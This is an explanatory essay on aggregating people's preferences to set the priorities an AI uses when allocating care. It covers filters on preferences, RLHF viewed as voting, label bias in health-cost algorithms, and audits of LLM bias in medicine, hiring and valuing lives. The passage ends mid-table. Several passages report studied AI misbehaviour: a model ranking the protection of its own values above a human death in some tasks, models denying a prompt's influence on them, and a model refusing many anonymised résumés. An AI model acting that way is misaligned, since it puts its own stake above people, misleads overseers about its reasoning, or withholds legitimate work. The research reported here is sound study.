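| Toss a coin, because everyone counts equally | Counted | Ignored |

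Harsanyi's filter would remove few preferences for sons, because most people who favour sons feel no malice towards girls. Dworkin's filter would remove almost everything in a vote about strangers, including the votes for equality. It would leave the preferences of people with something to gain, such as a father who needs support or a broker's clients. Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences are often hard to separate, and the father probably has both.

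In 1986, the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences." He noted that people do some of it themselves, because they have preferences about which of their preferences to act on. Freedman and colleagues used a similar filter when they asked which traits ought to count before asking anyone to choose between patients.

### Can a filter avoid assuming equality?

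Dworkin justified his filter by people's right to equal concern and respect. A supporter of son preference could reply that this assumes sons and daughters count equally, which is the point in dispute. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill towards everyone makes the same assumption if the goodwill has to be equal. If it can be unequal, it is compatible with son preference, because a person could wish girls well but wish boys better.

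Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, explain why any filter of this sort does more than correct the data. In their example, Mr A does not want to read a book, but he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. His second wish is not more important just because it is stronger, since what she reads is up to her. Anyone who gives his wish less weight for this reason no longer treats satisfying preferences as the only thing that matters.

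One could exclude the preferences that voters themselves would reject. Participants in the kidney study did not propose ranking patients by sex, and many Moral Machine users disowned their preference for executives when they moved the sliders. This approach does not need to assume that people have equal worth. But it protects girls only where most people already think sex should not count, which is where girls need protection least.

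Another argument starts from voting itself. A person who says the majority should decide gives every voter one vote, usually on the grounds that nobody's interests matter more than anyone else's. It would be odd to accept that reason when counting votes and reject it when allocating ventilators. This is a good reply to someone who defends son preference by pointing to a majority, but it fails against someone who supports voting only because it keeps the peace, or who would give extra votes to heads of households.

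A third approach is to set standards that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences, because these often lead societies into corruption and decline. They propose minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that preferences cannot override, with room for different values beyond them. They take the rule of law to mean predictable rules that apply impersonally to everyone. However, a hospital could apply a "boys first" rule predictably and without taking bribes. If the law allowed that rule, none of these standards would clearly exclude it, so the minimum would have to include equal treatment as well.

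So a filter that reliably protects the girl seems to need some premise about equality. Many people will find that premise more convincing than the claim that 60 votes can decide whether she lives. The veil of ignorance, discussed earlier, relies on a similar premise.

### Talking first, and limiting the vote

Many democrats would say that democracy is more than counting preferences. Feffer and colleagues cite arguments that discussion combined with voting leads to better results than voting alone. One reason, according to Goodin, is that people who have to defend their preferences in public tend to drop the ones they cannot defend. Voters might also learn from discussion that a daughter is as likely as a son to look after them.

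Discussion has limits too, because it is easy to say "families need heirs" when most of the audience agrees, and fathers may do most of the talking. A citizens' assembly can reduce this problem by choosing its members at random and hearing from the people a rule would harm. Researchers have retrained a language model on a simulated assembly, but a simulation cannot consent on anyone's behalf.

It also matters who takes part. In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks who should make such decisions. Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, says in the same article that experts need not follow public preferences they find problematic. This would keep a preference for executives out of cars, but unelected experts would decide which public preferences count.

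Constitutions are a more accountable way to limit what people can vote on. In 1943 the US Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that people's fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". A guarantee of equal protection would likewise rule out a vote on "boys first". People could still vote on whether to save the larger group, which jobs are essential in an epidemic, or whether a compensation fund should pay a broker's family more than a worker's.

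The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that people disagree about rights as well. Judges who settle these disagreements also vote, but there are fewer of them, and citizens don't get an equal say. The objection is strong when people take each other's rights seriously but disagree about details, such as whether to count years of life. Waldron assumes a society where most people are committed to individual and minority rights, so his argument gives less support to a majority that ranks girls below boys. Constitutions can also protect the wrong things, as the US Constitution did when it required the return of people who had escaped from slavery.

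### The vote inside the training

Developers of language models already combine people's judgements, though they usually wouldn't call it voting. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the mathematical objective they choose for reinforcement learning from human feedback works as a voting rule. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that sends the son to school, a system that learns to maximise approval may give that answer nearly every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites research showing that this kind of training can give minority groups less weight.

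Researchers now draw on social choice theory to make these rules explicit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys such work, including training several models to represent different points of view. It also covers AI that helps people deliberate, such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements a divided group might accept. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists two unsolved problems: how to protect minority values without splitting a system into a separate version for every group, and how to choose a model's written principles by a fair procedure.

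*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that recognising different values does not determine what a system should do with them. Developers could weight groups by population or equally, seek consensus, choose at random, let each user decide, or make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The paper recommends that developers report which views they exclude, who decided to exclude them, and whether the exclusion suppresses some populations more than others.

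In the ventilator example, satisfying the least satisfied group as far as possible means tossing a fair coin, since anything else would leave either the 60 or the 40 worse off. This rule treats the children equally because it treats the two groups of voters equally. It would also lead to a fair coin if 99 voters favoured the boy and one favoured the girl. But if all 100 favoured the boy, there would be no second group to satisfy, and the girl would never get the ventilator.

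## How does a ranking of people enter a system that nobody told to rank them?

A ranking of people more often enters a system through its data than through a deliberate decision, such as a hospital's vote to treat boys first, so the designers may not know it is there. A designer asks a program to predict something useful, such as which patients will need extra care, and the program scores one group below another because its data record how people treated that group in the past.

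### When spending stands in for need

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing to its sickest patients. It has no direct measure of how much care each patient needs, but it has years of bills, so the designer trains a program to predict next year's spending. Spending is often a reasonable proxy for need, since sicker people usually cost more to treat.

Two patients have the same illness, and treating either properly would cost $12,000 a year. The first gets all the care she needs. The second can afford only half, so her bills come to $6,000. A program that predicts spending will score the first patient at 12,000 and the second at 6,000. If the hospital offers nursing to everyone who scores above 10,000, only the first patient gets it, although the program predicted both patients' spending correctly.

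In this example:

score = need × share of the needed care that the patient gets

The share acts as w in the first section's decision rule. The first patient has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5, so the second would have to be twice as ill to get the same score. In this way, a factory worker with poor insurance could get a lower weight than a well-insured broker, and a girl whose parents take her to the doctor half as often as her brother could get a lower weight than he does. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this problem label bias, meaning that a program learns from a biased proxy instead of the outcome its designers care about.

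### The health-cost study

The best-known example comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives extra attention to people with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's medical costs and did not use race. The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

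The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes the gap to unequal access to health care, which makes white people more likely to seek treatment than equally sick minorities.

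Obermeyer and colleagues also calculated that replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites these figures as a warning to developers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered a single program at a single medical centre. The numbers may therefore be different elsewhere, but the mechanism could operate wherever equally ill people get different amounts of care.

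Health systems usually say such programmes aim to help the sickest, and a manager could not defend the original scores on that basis. The scores would be defensible if the aim were to save money, because a hospital can save most on expensive patients.

The researchers then trained their own versions of the program. When they changed the target from costs to the number of active chronic conditions, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The program's maker confirmed the original finding in data on about 3.7 million patients. The maker and the researchers also tested a target that combined costs with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same scores, by 84%.

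Medical societies have reconsidered formulas that explicitly use race. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 to stop taking race into account in lung tests because the old practice had left lung disease undiagnosed in many Black patients. Removing race could help in this case because the formula used it directly.

### Why deleting the trait may not help

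The health-cost program had no race variable to delete. The difference came from the bills, because the program used past bills to predict future ones. A hospital that deleted sex from its records would have the same problem with a neglected daughter. Her past bills would be low, so the program would predict low bills in future.

Other variables can also reveal the trait. In 2018 journalists reported that an experimental Amazon tool for ranking résumés had learned to mark down those containing the word "women's". *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) gives the example of "women's chess club". A designer could delete the word "women's", but schools, career breaks and hobbies also carry information about sex. Postcodes and work email addresses can carry information about occupation.

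Adding data can make matters worse. Suppose a financial district has plenty of clinics and a factory district has few, but people in both are equally ill. A patient's postcode then helps to predict spending but not illness. If the designer adds postcodes, the program will predict spending more accurately but become worse at finding sick people.

If a program is trained to predict illness itself, giving it the trait can help the disadvantaged group. Suppose doctors have recorded how ill each child in a sample is, and the program estimates illness in the rest from their past bills. If parents skip half their daughters' appointments but not their sons', bills of $6,000 indicate more serious illness in a girl than in a boy. A program given each child's sex can learn this, but one without that information will underestimate how ill the girls are. The hospital then has to choose between ignoring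 sex and giving equally ill children equal scores, and the law on direct discrimination may limit its choice.

### Equal error rates or equal selection rates

A hospital could also judge a program by its results. One test requires equal error rates, meaning the program selects the same share of boys as of girls among children who need care, and wrongly selects the same share of each among those who don't. Another requires equal selection rates, meaning the program selects the same share of all boys as of all girls.

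Suppose the records show that 40 of 100 boys needed extra care but only 20 of 100 girls did.

| | Boys | Girls, with equal error rates | Girls, with equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, with recorded need | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Selected, without recorded need | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Total selected | 36 | 23 | 36 |

With equal error rates, the program selects 13 fewer girls than boys. To select 36 girls, it needs different error rates for girls than for boys. Even if it finds every girl with a recorded need, as the last column assumes, it has to select 16 girls without one.

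The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that equal error rates also conflict with a third test, which requires selected people in both groups to be equally likely to have the recorded outcome. In the table, 83% of the selected boys have a recorded need (30 of 36), but with equal error rates only 65% of the selected girls do (15 of 23). A program that makes both kinds of mistake cannot pass this test and have equal error rates if the recorded outcome is more common in one group than in the other.

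The right choice depends on why the records differ. If girls really were healthier, equal selection would give 16 places to girls who didn't need them while ten sick boys went without. But suppose 40 girls were ill, and 20 of them never saw a doctor. If the program has equal error rates on paper and treats those 20 like the other girls without a recorded need, it finds 17 of the 40 sick girls (43%), compared with 75% of the sick boys. Selecting as many girls as boys would raise the girls' figure to 60%. A hospital that checks its program only against its own records cannot tell these two situations apart.

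This may help explain why *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed numerical method for routinely checking whether programs in use are biased.

### Changing one detail about a patient

Developers do not train general-purpose language models to predict hospital bills, so researchers have no single proxy to look for. Instead, they give a model the same case several times, changing only the person's sex, income or job, and compare its answers. Economists developed this paired-case method to test human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out identical résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names.

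In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues wrote 500 emergency cases with the help of one language model and tested nine others on them. Each case appeared once with no mention of the patient's background and 23 times with a label such as "low-income" or "homeless". The models answered four questions about each version, for a total of 432,000 answers. A later version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine*, used 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

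High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans, and low-income patients got fewer. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* says that high-income patients were "far more likely" to be offered these tests. The preprint singles out more modest increases, with testing scores for high-income patients rising by 7.4% in one version of Alibaba's Qwen model and 3.5% in another.

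A patient's income does not change what a scan would show about chest pain, so the difference has no obvious medical justification. Cost could justify it if the patient had to pay for the scan, but then a doctor should discuss the cost with the patient. Rich patients may not gain from the extra tests either, since unnecessary scans cost money and CT scans expose people to radiation.

Homeless patients got more care in some respects. Across all nine models, they were between 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points more likely to be classed as urgent. The models also recommended hospital admission for them more often, which may be reasonable for somebody who has nowhere to recover, and recommended mental health assessments about 41% more often. For a 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea, at least five of the nine models did not recommend a mental health assessment when the case included no background,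 but did if the patient was unemployed or homeless. Two doctors who reviewed this and similar cases found no clinical reason for the assessment.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, ran a similar test in China. They gave three Chinese models 19 cases, varied the patient's sex, income, education, ethnicity and insurance, and collected 45,600 answers. None of these traits significantly affected recommendations for advanced imaging. One of the models was from the Qwen family, so the American finding about scans may depend on the exact model, the language or how the question was asked. Omar and colleagues made the models choose from four levels of testing, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for the next steps and checked whether they included imaging.

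The Chinese models did recommend sending patients to another hospital more often if they had low incomes (by 0.8 percentage points) or no insurance (by 4.5 points). Liu and colleagues suspect that this reflects hospitals' reluctance to take on patients who may not pay. That would give the first hospital an economic reason to send these patients elsewhere, but the transfer doesn't help them.

The results for sex were mixed. In two of the eight cases used to assess patients' needs, the models agreed slightly more with treating pain when the patient was a man, by 0.13 and 0.17 points on a five-point scale. On a separate test of diagnosis, they were generally more likely to include the correct diagnosis in their top three when the patient was a woman, although sex made a significant difference in only three of the 19 cases. Some differences in diagnosis can be justified because certain diseases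 are more common in one sex, but different pain treatment for people with the same symptoms is harder to justify.

### Hiring and pay

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, giving each résumé 12 male and 12 female names. Across 43,200 requests, the models scored candidates with female names 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. A gap of that size would result if the woman scored one point higher in about 16 of every 100 pairs and the rest were ties. If models simply copied the inequality around them, we would expect them to favour men for jobs in Japan, where women hold about 11% of management posts.

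The table gives the preference for women in four of the models, measured as the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore name and gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.13 |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a preference of 0.34 without the instruction. Overall, Hoffstedde and colleagues found that the instruction did not meaningfully reduce the bias, and Llama's preference for women became significant only after the model was told to ignore gender.

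The résumés were identical apart from the name, so the women were no better qualified. The models also favoured women for jobs as nurses and secretaries, and most strongly for secretaries, a job that Japanese employers have traditionally given to women. Correcting for the shortage of women in management would therefore not justify all of the preference. One proposed explanation is that training on human feedback overcorrects for an older preference for men, but this experiment did not test it.

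Models do not favour women in every task. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT in which job advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and the model's assessments of candidates repeated these gendered patterns.

Models can also favour women in hiring but offer them less pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models 120 résumés with different names or pronouns. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. When asked separately what to pay a successful candidate, all of them except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average.

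The largest gap was 11 cents in the dollar, for consulting jobs in a model called Mistral. Across all industries, the gap was less than 3 cents. Even with a 3-cent gap, a woman's expected pay per application would be about 11% higher than a man's (1.1446 × 0.97 = 1.11), but that doesn't help a woman who gets the job and earns less than a man with the same résumé.

The difference in pay cannot reflect the candidates' skill or experience, because their résumés were the same. An employer could argue that it makes economic sense to pay women less if they will accept less, but that is an argument about market price, and it would justify any pay gap that workers were too weak to resist.

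### Who gets the emergency money?

Occupation has had less attention than sex, but one experiment shows that models can easily adopt it as a criterion without being told to. Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, asked six models to write a short program that decides who should get $1,000 from the government in an emergency. The request gave each person's age and profession (doctor, lawyer, student, retired, clerk or professor) but did not say that either should matter. Five of the models often used profession in their programs. They differed more on age, which GPT-4o used in 25% of its programs and Claude in 95%.

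Some of these rules may be reasonable, since a student probably needs $1,000 more than a lawyer does. But they then use profession as a proxy for need, which fails for a lawyer who has just lost her job or a retired man with a large fortune. The request also encouraged the models to use profession, because it included little other information. A better assistant would have asked what the money was for and whether the government knew people's incomes. An official who copied the program could end up ranking occupations without having decided to.

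### What the remedies can do

Choosing a better target has the strongest evidence, because it nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group in the health-cost study. The number of chronic conditions also comes from medical records, though, so it misses illness in people who never see a doctor. A hospital could reduce this error by examining a random sample of people, including some who rarely seek care, but that costs more than reusing its billing data.

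Paired cases show whether a system responds to a trait, but they would have missed the bias in the health-cost program. The program did not use race, so changing only a patient's race would not have changed the score. Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare real patients' scores with their health to find the bias. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires annual audits that compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it does not require a comparison of people from factory and banking families.

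The results of paired tests can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the person. When Arunasalam and colleagues changed the order of the options in two of their multiple-choice tasks, the choices of all six models changed substantially. An auditor therefore has to vary the order and wording, and repeat the test when a company replaces its model. Most of the models in these experiments are already several generations old.

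Hiding names worked much better than telling models to ignore them, and removed nearly all of the preference for women in the Japanese experiment. But GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests in which a filter had replaced the name with a marker. The résumés also contained few other clues to sex, whereas a real Japanese résumé normally includes a photograph. Prompts intended to make models fair were no more reliable in the American experiment. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking models for an explanation made them up to 40% less likely to hire anyone, and the 11-cent pay gap appeared under a prompt that told Mistral to evaluate everyone fairly.

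Challenging a model about a particular answer sometimes helps. Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment only after learning the patient's background, and it reversed 24 of those recommendations (60%). Some of these reversals may reflect a tendency to give way when a user objects, and a user can object only after noticing the problem.

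Human reviewers are poorly placed to notice this kind of bias. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether clinicians can reliably detect bias in a model's advice. A doctor normally can't compare the advice for a patient with the advice the model would give if the same patient had a different income. With a gap of 0.8 percentage points, a doctor who reviewed 1,000 low-income patients would see only about eight extra referrals, and each might look sensible. In the health-cost study, doctors could decide which patients to enrol after seeing the program's scores, but they corrected only a small part of its bias.

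## Do language models already value some lives above others?

In the hospital and hiring tests, researchers gave a model two versions of one case and compared its answers. Researchers can also ask a model directly which of two groups of people it would rather save, and repeat the question thousands of times with different groups. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* and reported that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life.

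If a hospital's AI used that ratio as a weight, it would give the ventilator to a Japanese patient with a 6% chance of survival before an American with a 50% chance, since 10 × 0.06 is more than 0.50. Whether GPT-4o's answers imply a preference this extreme depends on how the researchers calculated the 10 from individual choices.

### From forced choices to an exchange rate

The number is an exchange rate, meaning how many lives of one group a fitted model of preferences treats as equal to one life of another. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it in four steps:

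1. They showed the language model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer. It had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.
2. They gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Because the model's answers vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. An algorithm looked for the means and spreads that best explained the choices.
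3. They varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each group: U(N) = a ln N + b.
4. They found the numbers of people at which two groups' curves reach the same height.

The second step uses this formula:

chance of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ of X − μ of Y) ÷ √(σ² of X + σ² of Y))

The function Φ turns a gap in utility into a probability. If there is no gap, the probability is 50%. If the gap equals the combined spread (the square root in the formula), the probability is 84%.

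In the curve, b is the utility of saving one person from the group, because ln 1 is 0. The slope a shows how much the model cares about numbers, and each tenfold increase in N adds 2.3 × a. If two groups have the same slope, the formula for the exchange rate is short:

exchange rate = exp(gap in b ÷ a)

The result is very sensitive to the slope, a, because the calculation divides by it. The table assumes that saving one Japanese person has a utility 0.5 higher than saving one American, and that the combined spread is always 1.

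| Slope a | Saves one Japanese person over one American | Saves ten Americans over one American | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% of the time | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 88% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 68% | 12 |

The model leans towards the Japanese person equally often in every row. The exchange rate rises from 1.6 to 12 only because the number of people saved has less effect on the model's choices. In the last row, it would save one American over ten about a third of the time. An exchange rate of 10 therefore can't show on its own whether a model strongly favours one nationality or is barely affected by the number of people saved.

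If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of lives. For example, if the slope is 0.25 for Japan and 0.2 for the United States, and b is the same for both, one Japanese life equals one American life, but 1,000 Japanese lives equal about 5,600 American lives.

As in the Moral Machine survey, there was no option to rate two outcomes as equal. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models without a clear preference often gave the same letter whichever order the outcomes came in, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted the models' choices much better. A completely indifferent model would therefore get equal utilities and an exchange rate of 1. But a very slight, consistent preference would still move the rate away from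 1, and a small slope would magnify the effect.

GPT-4o also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Giving priority to people in poorer countries might explain that order, but not the preference for Japan. In a comparison by religion, the model appeared to trade about 10 Christian lives for one atheist's. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

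Their main argument for taking the preferences seriously is that the preferences are coherent. A model that answered at random would often prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The largest models did this less than 1% of the time across 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. Larger models also acted on their rankings more when they could answer freely. When asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

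### Retraining on a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace the preferences of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with those of an imaginary citizens' assembly. They wrote 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes. For each question, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, played six Americans whose ages, jobs, incomes and other details came from census records, and each one voted. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on four-fifths of the questions. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on the remaining questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

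The training rewarded the model for matching the share of votes, not just the winner. If p is the share of citizens who choose the first outcome and P is the model's probability of choosing it, the training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

It is smallest when P equals p. If 60% of an assembly would save a boy and 40% a girl, the trained model would save the boy about 60% of the time, like the lottery in proportion to votes discussed earlier. If a developer set the system to always give its most likely answer, it would save the boy every time, as under majority rule.

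The result shows that developers can easily shift a small model's stated preferences. It is weaker evidence that an assembly would improve them, because the method would work just as well with an assembly that preferred sons. The test questions also mostly combined outcomes that the model had already seen in training, since each of the 373 outcomes appeared in about 68 questions on average. One language model simulated all six citizens by predicting what Americans think, and the citizens voted without discussion.

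### The same choice in a different task

GPT-4o's utility rankings stayed very similar when Mazeika and colleagues changed the questions' wording, punctuation or option labels, or translated them into six other languages. But in real use, a comparison between two states of the world tends to come up while the chatbot is writing something, and users seldom ask for it directly.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models in that situation, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. Each model faced the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The two experiments produced over 1.2 million choices. One covered 50 outcomes, including preventing a death or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions.

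The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. But the correlation can be this high even when similar outcomes change places. If seven neighbouring outcomes out of 50 reversed their order and nothing else changed, it would still be 0.995. A model can rank any human life far above a sum of money in every task while changing the order in which it ranks the lives. 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and lives were among the less stable kinds. In the worst case, the correlation between Qwen's rankings of human lives in two tasks was 0.42.

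Exchange rates also varied across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest; for comparisons of lives with $1 million, it was 1.84 times. Trhlik and colleagues calculate rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, then divide one outcome's utility by the other's. If a life in one region has a utility of 3 in every task, and a life in another has 2 in a news article but 0.8 in a Reddit post, the rate moves from 1.5 to 3.75, a 2.5-fold shift. Because the methods differ, one can't combine the 2.47 with the ten-to-one figure to conclude that the rate for Japanese and American lives lies between, say, 6 and 16. Trhlik and colleagues' ratios also become huge when the second utility is close to zero, so the median is more informative than the extreme cases.

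A few changes altered the conclusion completely. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings, which included a news article. An auditor who tested only one setting could therefore report an alarming result or nothing at all, depending on the setting.

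In the other experiment, the models compared countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Compared with their own average, all five favoured rich Western countries more when they had no task and poorer countries more when writing a video script. The setting with no task was therefore not a neutral baseline either. Rewording the questions had a much smaller effect than changing the task. For one of the Llama models, the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons and rewording in 10%.

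### Women and men, rich and poor

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) compared men with women, and richer people with poorer people, which neither of the previous two papers did. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. Each model answered both with and without reasoning first.

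Every combination of group sizes appeared equally often, so we can work out which fixed weight would produce each result. Of the 100 combinations, the first group is larger in 45, the second in 45, and the two are equal in 10. A machine that counted each poor person as 1.9 rich people would save the rich group in the 25 combinations where it was at least twice as large, and the poor group in the other 75.

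| Comparison | Average choice | Fixed weight that would give this share |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women, 53% | 1, with most ties going to women |
| Nigerians and Americans | Nigerians, 56% | About 1.1 |
| Young and old people | The young, 67% | About 1.45 |
| Poor and rich people | The poor, 75% | About 1.9 |
| Left-handed and right-handed people | Neither, 50% | 1 |

Real models are less regular than this, and the averages combine models that behave differently. Still, the weights make the results easier to compare. The models gave women almost no advantage beyond breaking ties. Their preference for the poor was much stronger. They saved the rich group in only 25 of the 100 combinations, although it was larger in 45, so they must have saved the smaller, poorer group in at least 20.

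This is roughly the opposite of what Moral Machine users did when they saved executives over homeless people. It suggests that a model would favour the factory worker over the broker if it classed them as poor and rich, but the study did not test occupations. It also provides little evidence about sons and daughters, since the options described people who identify as male or female, not anyone's children.

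Reasoning reduced these preferences. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved the larger group 97% of the time, compared with 82% for models that answered immediately. GPT-5.2 chose the poor group 85% of the time without reasoning and 74% with it. In terms of fixed weights, one poor person counted as much as nearly three rich people without reasoning and about 1.8 with it.

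In every comparison except wealth, GPT-5.2 saved the larger group more than 95% of the time, even without reasoning, so any fixed weight it gave one group over another could not have been above about 1.2. If it had counted one American as ten Nigerians, or the reverse, it would have saved the larger group only about half the time. This does not refute the result for GPT-4o, which is an older model and was tested on different countries. But a similar test could easily check an exchange rate of 10, by offering the model one Japanese person or five Americans and seeing which it saves.

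GPT-5.2 also refused to answer some questions, almost always when the groups were the same size. In one kind of case, the reason it gave was that it would not decide by gender alone. The researchers discarded the refusals, which is reasonable for measuring preferences. But the refusals may be the most important answers for a hospital, because a system that refuses to choose between equal claims leaves the hospital free to decide by coin toss.

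### A sentence that changes the choice

Blandfort and colleagues mainly tested how easily a short cue could change these choices. They added a cue favouring one group, then the same cue favouring the other. One cue mentioned a survey in which people preferred saving the favoured group, another said that the user would prefer it, and a third gave three examples in which the model had already chosen that group. On average, a cue moved the choices between groups by 15 percentage points, while repeating the questions without a cue moved them by only about one.

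A model could appear impartial and still be easier to sway in one direction than the other. Without reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast chose men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male did not change this, but when the researchers told it that it was female, it saved women 99% of the time. Of the cases where a model showed no significant preference at first, 44% had a significant imbalance in how easily the model could be swayed each way.

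Nearly 18% of the significant effects went in the opposite direction to the one the prompt encouraged. In a small trial with a more realistic prompt, GPT-5.2 had to decide which patients to treat first after a disaster. One group had arrived by private ambulance from a wealthy neighbourhood and the other on foot from a bus station. The model put the people from the bus station first 47% of the time. That share rose to 88% when the prompt included a statement that the hospital's head of emergency medicine preferred to treat the ambulance patients first, and to 81% when the stated preference was for the people from the bus station.

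The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation, since they often objected to a cue as discriminatory and then overcorrected. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, the models usually recognised the cue but said it had made no difference. They said this in 78% of the cases where a significant effect went in the wrong direction. So a hospital can't find out whether its prompt has influenced the system just by asking it.

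In choices between groups, reasoning reduced the effect of appeals to the user's wishes or feelings by about two-thirds, but more than tripled the effect of the three examples. The models seem to have treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they should follow. Developers often put past decisions in a prompt to show a system what they want. If a triage system's examples came from a hospital that treated boys before girls, a model that reasons carefully might be more likely to copy that pattern.

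### Crash dilemmas in other languages

For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, published in 2025, Jin and colleagues translated the Moral Machine's own dilemmas into more than 100 languages and tested 19 language models on them. How closely a model's answers matched those of human users varied considerably with the language. Blandfort and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models respond to the language of a dilemma as well as to the people in it.

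This is compatible with the finding that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed in seven languages, because those utilities covered hundreds of very different outcomes. As in the writing tasks, a model could keep the same broad ranking in every language and still choose differently between saving a man and saving a woman.

When a model answers differently in different languages and nobody designed it to, the differences are hard to interpret. Some people might welcome them as a sign that the model adapts to local values, but a Spanish-speaking nurse in Texas and a hospital in Colombia would both get the answers that go with Spanish, whatever the law or the patients' wishes in either place. Two doctors on the same ward could also get different priorities because one of them typed in English.

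### Do the preferences affect anything else?

A ranking that appears only when a researcher asks for it would matter less than one that guides a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences guide their work by offering them outcomes they seemed to prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, using outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or religions. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, so the preferences were as coherent as in the earlier work.

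The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other models judged each pair of texts without being told which version of the prompt had produced which text.

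| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
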